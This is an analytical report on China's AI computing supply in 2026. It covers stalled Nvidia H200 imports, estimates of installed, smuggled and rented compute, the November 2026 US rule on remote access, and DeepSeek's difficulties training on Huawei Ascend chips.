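Nvidia's H200 was the most powerful chip that Chinese companies could legally have imported to ease this shortage. Washington may have licensed as many as a million for 2026. About 600,000 reached Hong Kong, but probably no more than 100,000 had reached companies on the mainland by the end of November. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong equal about eight months of Huawei's output in rated computing power. Beijing is mostly responsible for that loss, though its share is smaller if Chinese companies would otherwise have bought far more H200s than Washington's licences allowed.

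### From licences to deliveries

An H200 bound for China needs a US export licence and a separate Chinese import approval. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* describes the American conditions, which date from 13 January 2026. US officials review each application case by case. The exporter must give assurances about supply to American customers, submit the chips to third-party testing, and prevent remote access by prohibited users. Wang and Delach add that sales to China can't exceed half of sales to American customers.

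The United States allowed ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report. If all ten licensed companies had the same limit, the United States allowed sales of up to one million in total.

Early in 2026, Beijing authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, though Wang and Delach note that the companies hadn't yet turned the approvals into purchase orders. With a limit of 100,000 each, the three could have bought only 300,000 anyway. By July, Beijing was considering a total of under 200,000 for all companies. Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that this was less than half of what Chinese companies had requested. Each company had to specify how many chips it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China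 to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

Deliveries were much smaller. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had licences but hardly any had received chips. ByteDance and Tencent got about 10,000 each in the following weeks. AsiaOne reports that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and intermediaries had brought in small additional quantities.

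Nvidia's revenue provides a rough check on these numbers. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne. Before the shortage drove up unofficial prices, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in mainland China, or about $38,000 per chip including the rest of the server. If Nvidia charged $25,000 to $38,000 per chip, that revenue would correspond to 63,000 to 96,000 H200s. Some of those may still be in Hong Kong, so 100,000 is a high estimate of deliveries to the mainland.

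| Stage | H200s |
| --- | --- |
| US ceiling, if all ten companies could buy 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Authorised by Beijing for three companies, early 2026 | 400,000 |
| Requested by Chinese companies, by July | over 400,000 |
| Total Beijing was considering in July | under 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November | about 600,000 |
| Delivered to the mainland, by November | probably 30,000 to 100,000 |

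The revenue can't also include payment for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because Nvidia would then have sold them for $4,000 each or less. Nvidia or its partners probably still own most of them. In August Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly reserved for Chinese customers, according to now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a Chinese summary of the same Financial Times report. Ownership matters for 2027 because Chinese companies would need only Beijing's approval to bring in chips they already own, while Nvidia could sell any it still owns elsewhere.

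Weak demand doesn't seem to explain the lack of imports. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking over 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, about three times the price a year earlier. A university also agreed that month to pay 437,350 yuan each for two H200 cards, according to EconoTimes.

### How the H200s figured in forecasts for 2026

Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, forecast early in 2026 that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent. For comparison, one campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will hold more than 300,000 B300-equivalents.

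Grunewald expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60% of the total and China-made Ascend chips to supply about 25%. The table converts these shares at 2.3 H100e per B300.

| Source of chips | Share | B300-equivalents | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legally imported H200s | 60% | 192,000 | 442,000 |
| Ascends made in China | 25% | 80,000 | 184,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through proxies | 15% | 48,000 | 110,000 |
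| Total | 100% | 320,000 | 736,000 |

The forecast therefore implies imports of about 440,000 H200s. This was reasonable at the time, because Beijing had authorised 400,000 for three companies alone.

A separate figure of 230,000 for imports is harder to fit into this total. In B300-equivalents, it would be 72% of the total instead of 60%. It can't be a number of H200s, because 230,000 H200s equal only 100,000 B300-equivalents, or 31% of the total. It most likely includes smuggled chips, because legal imports and the whole of the last category add up to 240,000. It could also be the average of a skewed forecast, in which a few very high outcomes raise the average above the typical case.

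Without any H200s, Grunewald's total falls by 60% to 128,000 B300-equivalents, below the bottom of the 90% interval. Counting 100,000 delivered H200s raises it to about 171,000. Grunewald estimated that the full 320,000 could train about six models on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 at once, so the expected H200s alone would have been enough for three or four.

But the forecast also has far fewer Ascends than Epoch AI's later estimate of 880,000 H100e, or about 383,000 B300-equivalents. Using that number in place of Grunewald's 80,000 changes the picture:

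| B300-equivalents in 2026 | Grunewald's Ascend figure | Epoch AI's Ascend figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With 442,000 H200s | 320,000 | 623,000 |
| With 100,000 H200s | 171,000 | 474,000 |
| With no H200s | 128,000 | 431,000 |

If Epoch AI is right, China acquired more compute in 2026 than Grunewald expected, even though most of the H200s never arrived. Losing all of them would then cut the year's total by 31% instead of 60%, though the absolute loss is the same. The totals in the right-hand column may be up to 48,000 too high, because Epoch AI's estimate could include some of the Ascends that Grunewald put in the last category.

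The two Ascend figures differ mostly because of memory. Grunewald expected a shortage of HBM to limit how many Ascends Huawei could assemble. The forecast of 184,000 H100e corresponds to about 240,000 910Cs, close to the number that SemiAnalysis thought Chinese-made HBM could support. Epoch AI's estimate includes a combined 706,000 H100e from 950PRs, which need no HBM, and 910Cs with foreign HBM, which nearly equals the gap of 696,000 between the two estimates. The match is probably partly a coincidence, since Grunewald may have allowed for some stockpiled memory, but the 950PR alone accounts for over half of the gap.

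### One million H200s or three million

On paper, a million H200s would have provided about 14% more compute than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. If Huawei's chips deliver only as much in practice as 650,000 to 700,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, the H200s would have provided about 1.5 times as much compute. They would also have had around 20% more memory bandwidth than all of Huawei's chips for the year.

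| H200s | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output, on paper | After discounting Huawei's chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 (upper estimate of deliveries) | 11% | about 15% |
| 600,000 (waiting in Hong Kong) | 68% | about 90% |
| 1,000,000 (US ceiling) | 114% | about 150% |
| 3,000,000 (McGuire's scenario) | 340% | about 440% |

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, considered a much larger case: three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. In that scenario, China would acquire more compute in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would still produce only just under a million H100e in 2028 using Chinese memory alone, which supports an even stronger version of McGuire's claim.

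McGuire also shows that three million chips, divided equally between Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, would give each company 750,000, enough to build a data centre almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Colossus was the largest data centre operating when McGuire wrote, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. Under the US limit of 100,000 chips, a company could build a data centre about 36% as large. The 10,000 chips that several companies received are equivalent to under 4% of Colossus.

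McGuire defends three million H200s as a modest number because they would account for only about 9% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia makes in 2026, while China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before export controls. The share is 13% using Epoch AI's lower estimate of Nvidia's output. These percentages show that Chinese companies might have wanted that many chips, but not that Nvidia could have supplied them. Three million is about half of the 5.9 million chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, and Nvidia would have had to use scarce production capacity to make an older model.

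The American sales cap also rules it out. Suppose the cap covers all Nvidia chips, and Nvidia sells every one of its 5.9 million in either the United States or China. Sales to China could then be at most half of sales to the United States:

maximum for China = 5.9 million ÷ 3 ≈ 2 million

Customers in other countries would buy some of the chips, so the real limit would be lower. It would be much lower still if the cap counts only H200s, because most American customers want newer chips. McGuire used three million to test what unrestricted sales might do, before the US government published these conditions, so that number is too high for a counterfactual under them.

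Nvidia could supply around 700,000 chips, counting the 600,000 in Hong Kong and up to 100,000 already delivered. It could probably have supplied a million, since McGuire's production figures imply that it made about 900,000 Hopper chips in 2025, though these included other models. Chinese companies could probably have afforded a million, which would have cost $25 billion to $38 billion at $25,000 to $38,000 each. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered weaker workstation cards with a combined sticker price of over $35 billion. Three million H200s would have cost $75 billion to $114 billion. A plausible loss for 2026 is therefore between 600,000 and 900,000 H100e, most of which will affect the compute available in 2027 because companies need time to install chips.

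### Dividing the loss between Beijing and Washington

The US State Department's security review caused the first delay in early February. By May the United States had approved H200 sales to ten companies, and from then on the Chinese government was the main obstacle. It let in small batches in the summer but, to protect demand for domestic chips, wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland.

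Regulators did allow companies to use the remaining chips in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. But according to now Finance, Hong Kong lacks the data centres, and possibly the power, for large numbers of them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Some of the chips could still be used there, which would reduce the loss.

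Nvidia became a third obstacle in November, when interim chief executive Colette Kress said outright that shipments had stopped. A forecast of zero revenue alone would have been weak evidence of this. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue from them* (Stan, 2026) reported such a forecast in August. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in the following quarter.

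Kress gave no reason, and the available evidence is consistent with both political and commercial explanations. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 licences, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". That suggests American political pressure played a part. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason not to send more chips, because 600,000 were waiting for Beijing's approval. In September an Nvidia spokesperson had blamed both outdated US controls and China's import limits, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026).

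Three ways of dividing the loss give very different answers:

| Assumption | Beijing's share | Washington's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong count as lost | 100% | 0% |
| The same chips were ready in February, and each government is responsible for the months it delayed them | about 70% | about 30% |
| Chinese companies would have bought three million without any limits | about 31% | about 69% |

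The first method ignores earlier delays and assigns all of the loss to Beijing, because the chips in Hong Kong lacked only Beijing's approval when AsiaOne reported on them in early November. The second method counts the ten months from February to November and assigns the first three to Washington and the other seven to Beijing. It assumes that Beijing would have honoured its early authorisation and admitted the chips in February. If Nvidia didn't have them ready until the summer, Washington's review caused none of the loss and Beijing's share is again 100%.

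The third method subtracts the 100,000 delivered chips from McGuire's three million, leaving 2.9 million. It attributes 900,000 of these to Beijing, because the United States would have licensed them, and the two million above the US ceiling to Washington. This probably gives Washington too large a share. Nvidia would have struggled to supply those two million, and Beijing, which refused most of the chips that Washington did allow, might well have refused them too.

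The first two methods are better suited to the H200s that Chinese companies could have received in 2026, so Beijing was responsible for at least about two-thirds of their absence. This division of responsibility doesn't cover the loss of Blackwell chips.

### Whether the imports were worth having

Chinese commentators disagreed about whether to accept the H200s even while Chinese companies were asking for them. In the commentary that Wang and Delach surveyed, supporters of buying argued that China had the engineers and applications, and mainly lacked compute. Limited access to the best chips slowed training and restricted how widely companies could deploy their models. Securities Times, a state-run financial newspaper, reported that developers still preferred the H100 and H200 for heavy training work.

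Wang and Delach also cite a July 2025 interview in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, for the claim that the H200 couldn't meet the needs of training trillion-parameter models. The interview was almost certainly about the H20, the only one of the two chips that Nvidia was preparing to sell in China that month, so it is weak evidence against the much faster H200.

The main argument against buying was that Washington could cut off supplies again, as it had with the H20. In December 2025, Economic Daily, another state newspaper, argued that a temporary relaxation couldn't repair the trust that erratic US policy had damaged. Critics were also suspicious because Huang and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American software.

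The fear of another cutoff was partly justified. The State Department held up the chips within two months of Trump's decision to allow them, and Nvidia stopped shipping them within a year of that decision. But an installed H200 keeps working after deliveries stop. The risk of a cutoff is a good reason not to plan a series of data centres around future H200 shipments or neglect domestic chips, but a much weaker reason to leave 600,000 existing chips in storage during a shortage.

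Security concerns are different because they also apply to chips already installed. State media warned that foreign chips could allow outsiders to track systems or shut them down, and the dispute over alleged backdoors in the H20 made it harder to present the H200 as safe. These concerns might justify keeping the chips out of military or other critical systems, but they don't explain why Beijing would let ByteDance use 10,000 of them on the mainland and want it to keep the rest outside.

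A desire to protect domestic chipmakers explains that better. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also thinks Beijing wants to build demand for Chinese chips rather than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Early in 2026, Beijing also considered requiring companies to buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order. This would have secured customers for Chinese chipmakers while still allowing H200 imports, but buyers would have struggled to find enough domestic chips.

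The critics' last objection was that each new generation of models written for CUDA would make a later move to Huawei's CANN more expensive. This cost is real, but most of it would come after the next one to three years, while the lack of compute affects developers immediately. Chinese companies also already had large amounts of CUDA code, so more H200s would have delayed their move to CANN more than created a new dependence.

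In July Beijing tried to reconcile the two positions by planning to admit a limited number of H200s for training while asking companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference. Analysts cited by Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) saw this as a temporary way to ease the training bottleneck without abandoning self-sufficiency. The plan fits the hardware fairly well, since Huawei's software problems are worst in training and its chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. But 10,000 chips per company would do little for training at the largest scale, and even the full 200,000 would have left two-thirds or more of the chips in Hong Kong unused.

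## Compute already installed in China or rented abroad

Chinese developers entered 2026 with a large stock of chips, which has reduced the effect of losing the H200s. In spring 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that they had access to about 2.8 million H100e, with 1.8 million in China and 1 million rented in foreign data centres. The 600,000 to 900,000 H200s they went without would have increased this total by 21% to 32%. The chips in China will keep working whatever either government does. The rented compute is less secure, because the US rule of November 2026 requires data centres to get licences to keep supplying it in bulk.

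### Counting the chips

Aqib Zakaria, the ChinaTalk analyst who made the estimate, added up four sources of compute.

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.5 million H20s, 116,000 H800s, older A100s and A800s |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | H100s, H200s and B200s |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei Ascends (78%) |
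| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Mostly data centres in Southeast Asia |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Zakaria is most confident about the legal purchases, because analysts can work out Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China from the companies' published accounts. The smuggling and rental figures come from simulations that draw thousands of random values for each unknown quantity. Zakaria claims only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

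The ends of the overall range are almost exactly the sum of the four low ends (1.75 million) and the sum of the four high ends (4.8 million). This range is too wide for a 90% range unless the four errors move together, since all four estimates are unlikely to be far too high or far too low at once. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

A Chinese official figure gives some support to the count of chips inside China. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million PFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s) at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese official statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. Zakaria's figure is 1.8 million with smuggled chips and 1.4 million without them.

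This stock is worth much more for decode than for training. The 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, but they have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s. For decode, the H20s alone are therefore worth roughly the H100e total for all the chips in China. Much less of the stock is suited to training, for which Chinese companies need their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, according to ChinaTalk. The H800s and all the smuggled chips together come to about 570,000 H100e, shared among many companies. The Ascends add to this, but developers have found that they have software problems and fall short in delivered performance.

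### Working backwards from demand

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI services and training runs need, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. The two didn't compare numbers until both had finished. Corvino's calculation goes like this:

inference chips = 237,000 H100e of continuous work ÷ 55% utilisation = 431,000

training chips = 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 usable hours per chip = 128,000

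total stock = about 558,000 ÷ 20% fleet utilisation = 2.8 million

The 237,000 H100e figure is a sum of estimates for different uses. The largest is 50,000 H100e for business use through APIs, which Corvino puts at about 40% of the American level. Surveillance, military and industrial systems account for 45,000, the estimate Corvino trusts least. Some 300 million casual users of chatbots and AI features together need only about 1,000. For training, Corvino starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and adds 50% to allow for under-reporting. The annual training budget equals about 70 such runs.

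The last step influences the result by far the most and has the least evidence behind it. Corvino chose 20% based on conversations and the range others commonly propose, and considers 10% to 30% plausible. The stock would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The two estimates would still have been compatible if the supply-side estimate had been twice as high or a third lower, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

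The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines fleet utilisation as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because Corvino divided the inference work by 55% and allowed for training clusters that stand idle for eight months of the year. On average, about 271,000 H100e are busy at any moment, with 237,000 used for inference and 34,000 for training. Dividing this figure by fleet utilisation, instead of the 558,000, halves the estimate.

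| Fleet utilisation | Stock by Corvino's method | Stock if only busy chips count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

A stock of 2.8 million H100e would be busy just under 10% of the time with this workload. That is hard to reconcile with the high prices and unfilled orders of 2026, unless many of the chips were still in transit, broken or waiting for a data centre, or Corvino has missed a lot of demand. The supply-side count is the better guide to how many chips there are, while the demand-side count is more useful as a sign that a large share of them may be idle.

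Demand is also growing fast enough to use up spare chips. Worldwide AI use, measured in tokens, has grown about fivefold a year. If Chinese inference grew that much in 2026 and training stayed level, Corvino's 558,000 H100e for inference and training would have to increase to about 2.3 million, more than all the compute in China at the end of 2025. This is probably an overestimate, because better software and smaller models would reduce the chips needed per token.

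### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is higher than ChinaTalk's figure. Using this estimate instead of Zakaria's 452,000 would bring China's total to about 3 million.

Epoch AI's figure combines two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted from legitimate sales, about 282,000 H100e. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false, then scaled it up on the assumption that outsiders detect around a quarter of all smuggling, which gave 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles and added chips that bypass these sellers, which gave 700,000. The combined figure is closer to the higher estimate because Epoch AI averaged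 two sets of simulations that both include a few very large outcomes.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, though the indictment specifically traces only $510 million of it to China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres, but Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. A single case can therefore change these estimates a lot. News of the Supermicro indictment raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

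The two estimates are closer in number of chips (378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI) than in H100e. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth more than two H100s. The Financial Times found that the Blackwell B200 was the most widely available chip on the Chinese grey market that year.

Smuggled chips are probably less useful than the same chips bought openly. Nvidia won't service them. Chinese engineers can presumably fix some faults, but Zakaria considers it an open question how well. Many also arrive in small lots. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, which is enough to serve models or run experiments but far too few for a large training run.

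Smuggling may have slowed since. Epoch AI suggests that the exposure of several big operations could reduce it. H200 server prices in mainland China had tripled by October 2026, which shows that smugglers weren't meeting demand. The chips already in the country are a lasting gain, but Chinese developers can't count on another 300,000 to 500,000 H100e every year.

### Gaming and workstation cards

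Chinese companies can still legally buy some of Nvidia's graphics cards for gaming PCs and workstations. By the Financial Times' count, they bought more than one million cards in a single year. Zakaria's total includes only data-centre chips, so it excludes these cards.

US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), the peak rate in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800. A card that Nvidia doesn't design or market for data centres generally needs no licence if it scores below 4,800, so by this measure each one is worth at most about 0.3 H100e. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered 3 million newer workstation cards in 2026, of which Nvidia may deliver 5% to 10%, or at most 45,000 to 90,000 H100e.

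These cards use graphics memory instead of HBM. Even the RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's top workstation card of 2025, reads its memory at 1.8 TB/s, a little over half the H100's rate. They also lack NVLink, so they exchange data over PCIe, whose current version carries about a seventh as much as NVLink. In a large training run, the cards would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. They work much better for models that fit on one card or a few, which include most image generators, smaller language models and many recommendation systems. Companies can also use them to adapt small models to particular tasks. Using them for such work frees H20s and Ascends for larger models, but they can't replace H200s in training.

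### Renting compute abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it couldn't legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it is. So ByteDance couldn't buy Blackwells to install in Malaysia unless the seller had a licence, but it could pay another company to install them there and use them from Beijing.

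The largest known arrangement is a cluster that Oracle, an American cloud company, runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Zakaria treats its size as the biggest unknown in the rental estimate. ByteDance also works with Nvidia through another provider, Aolani Cloud, and Zakaria includes projects by Alibaba and Tencent across Southeast Asia. Tencent has reportedly arranged to use about 100,000 GPUs from Oracle, which would be 100,000 H100e if they are H100s or 230,000 if they are B300s. Chip counts are public for only a few sites, such as those that serve INF Tech, a smaller Chinese company, so Zakaria scaled the total up to allow for unreported deals.

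According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed also built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found in those data centres came in the same mix as the missing ones, they amount to about 190,000 H100e, nearly a fifth of Zakaria's estimate for all rented compute.

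King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower limit comes from reported deals, and King considers it likely to be near the truth if the reports are accurate. The upper limit is all the compute Chinese companies could conceivably rent, and King doesn't think they rent anything close to it. To calculate it, King started with the 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting chips in China and those belonging to companies that don't rent them out left 16 million. Subtracting the compute that American frontier labs use left 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduced this to 9 million.

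King calculates that 670,000 H100e would increase China's compute by over 60%. That implies a base of about 1.1 million H100e, which probably leaves out smuggled chips. Using Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million H100e in China, the increase would be 37%, or 56% with Zakaria's own rental estimate. Either way, renting has given Chinese developers at least as much compute as importing all the H200s in Hong Kong would have, and much of it is on better chips.

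Chinese developers can probably use compute rented abroad for large training runs. Zakaria doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and the foreign sites, but the chips that exchange data constantly during a run can all be in the same building. The developer only has to send the training data in advance and collect the finished model. Delay would be a serious problem only if a developer split one run between China and Malaysia. A reader of Zakaria's article made the same objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the greater obstacle. Those restrictions would affect training on customers' data and serving users in China, but they matter less for training on public text or serving customers elsewhere.

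### The US rule of November 2026

The Trump administration's rule changes which countries chips can go to without a licence and which customers data centres can serve with them. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The Commerce Department can add more countries.

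The other requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries under US arms embargoes. The exemption for American companies covers only the five-country requirement. Oracle can therefore send chips to its own data centres in Johor without a licence, unless it will use them to serve ByteDance on a large scale.

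Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives:

H100s below the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

B300s below the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 220

The B300 scores so high because the rules use the precision that gives the highest result, which for this chip is 4-bit. Three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would just fit under the limit. That much compute is small for a frontier developer but not trivial. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the V3 training run, which 760 H100s could repeat in about five months.

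A company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster into small ones, because the threshold applies to the combined compute of data centres networked to work as a single system. Chinese customers could still rent small amounts from many unconnected operators. But supplying all of the compute in Zakaria's rental estimate would take over 1,300 separate sites, each at the threshold, and none of them could train a large model quickly.

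BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses posts for social media users or products for online shoppers. This should let ByteDance keep renting chips for TikTok's recommendations. But the same chips can run language models, so operators will have to find out what their customers use them for. Data centres in the United States also seem to fall outside the new requirement, which covers chips that are exported or transferred within a foreign country.

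Data centres already providing compute above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, a separate 30-day provision protects some shipments that were already on their way. An operator that later starts serving Chinese customers with chips it originally bought for someone else also needs a licence.

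The stated penalty for existing suppliers affects their future chip purchases, while the chips they already have would keep running. A large cloud company can't risk losing access to Nvidia, so it will probably stop renting to Chinese customers if it doesn't get a licence. A small operator with mostly Chinese customers has less to lose and might finish its contracts. But finishing them could carry other risks, because the rule also contains claims about the legality of past deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable claims.

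The rule's strictness will depend heavily on licensing. BIS will judge applications case by case, with no stated presumption of denial. It also, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to TechSpot, McGuire told The Wall Street Journal that this showed the Commerce Department had resisted publishing it. BIS is part of that department, so the agency that handles applications may be less keen on the policy than those that wrote it. Trade diplomacy could also weaken the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) notes that Trump left on the day of the announcement for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping, and that he called relations with China very good.

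The rule could also reduce the supply of Chinese-designed chips, because it gives designers in China fewer ways to show a foreign chipmaker such as TSMC that their designs don't need a licence. That mostly threatens smaller designers that still have chips made abroad, since Huawei already depends on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

### How much compute the rule could remove

BIS gave no figure for the compute affected, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Zakaria's rental estimate allows a rough calculation.

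Suppose a quarter of the rented compute falls outside the rule. Recommender systems make up about 13% of the inference in Corvino's estimate, and the rest of the quarter allows for small sites and data centres in the United States. The one-quarter figure is a guess, since nobody has published a breakdown of what Chinese companies run abroad. The loss depends on how much of the remaining three-quarters operators stop supplying, because BIS refuses them a licence or because they don't apply.

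| Share of covered compute that operators withdraw | If China rents 600,000 H100e | If it rents 1.03 million | If it rents 1.8 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 110,000 | 190,000 | 340,000 |
| Half | 225,000 | 385,000 | 675,000 |
| All | 450,000 | 770,000 | 1,350,000 |

If BIS licensed every existing arrangement, the loss would be zero. The middle case, 385,000 H100e, is about 14% of ChinaTalk's total and more than five months of Huawei's 2026 output. None of the loss has to occur before mid-February 2027, so the rule has probably had little effect on the compute available in 2026. The table may understate the possible loss, because Zakaria made the estimate in the spring and Chinese companies had until November to rent more.

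The rule could deprive Chinese companies of even more compute in future rentals. By Zakaria's figures, they had access to about 5% of the world's AI chips through foreign data centres. The same share of the 23 million H100e that Nvidia is making in 2026 would be another 1.2 million H100e, more than all of Huawei's production for the year. Chinese companies might not have been able to afford that much, and cloud providers have plenty of other customers. But Washington can withhold new chips more easily than those already in a Malaysian data centre, because the supplier needs the licence before it ships them.

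Washington is responsible for this loss, while Beijing is mostly responsible for the absence of the H200s. As long as Chinese developers could rent Blackwells in Johor, the lack of H200s on the mainland hurt them less than the number of chips suggests. If they lose that access in 2027, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be enough to replace the rented compute in the middle case, provided the chips are still there and Beijing lets them in.

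## DeepSeek's attempts to train and serve models on Huawei chips

In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a planned model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia chips. It lost months of work and got no model from the attempt. By December 2026, it was serving a newer model, V4.1 Flash, to large numbers of users on Ascend 950DTs. Each 950DT handled between a third and two-fifths as much work as a rival chip that is probably Nvidia's B200. DeepSeek can therefore make up for missing Nvidia chips in serving by using 2.5 to 3 times as many Ascends, if it can get them.

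### The failed training runs

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and hoped to release R2 in May. In mid-August, with R2 still unreleased, the Financial Times reported, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek after R1's success to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes the newspaper as blaming "persistent technical issues" during R2's training. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still hadn't completed a successful training run on Ascend chips, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025). DeepSeek then moved training back to Nvidia chips and kept working with Huawei on inference.

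Many outlets repeated this story, but they relied on the same three people, so their agreement adds no evidence. The outlets differ on when the pressure began. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* dates it to the months after R1's release. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) places it after the United States stopped H20 sales in April.

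The reasons for the failure are less certain than the failure itself. Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model* relays an account from The Register that DeepSeek failed after months of attempts because the chips were unstable, the links between them were slow and the software was immature. But The Decoder attributes those three complaints to industry sources who were comparing Chinese chips with Nvidia's in general. They are plausible explanations for R2, since a large training run depends on stable chips, fast links and mature software. Outsiders don't know how many chips DeepSeek used or how far its runs got, so they can't tell which problem mattered most.

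### How much of the delay was due to the chips

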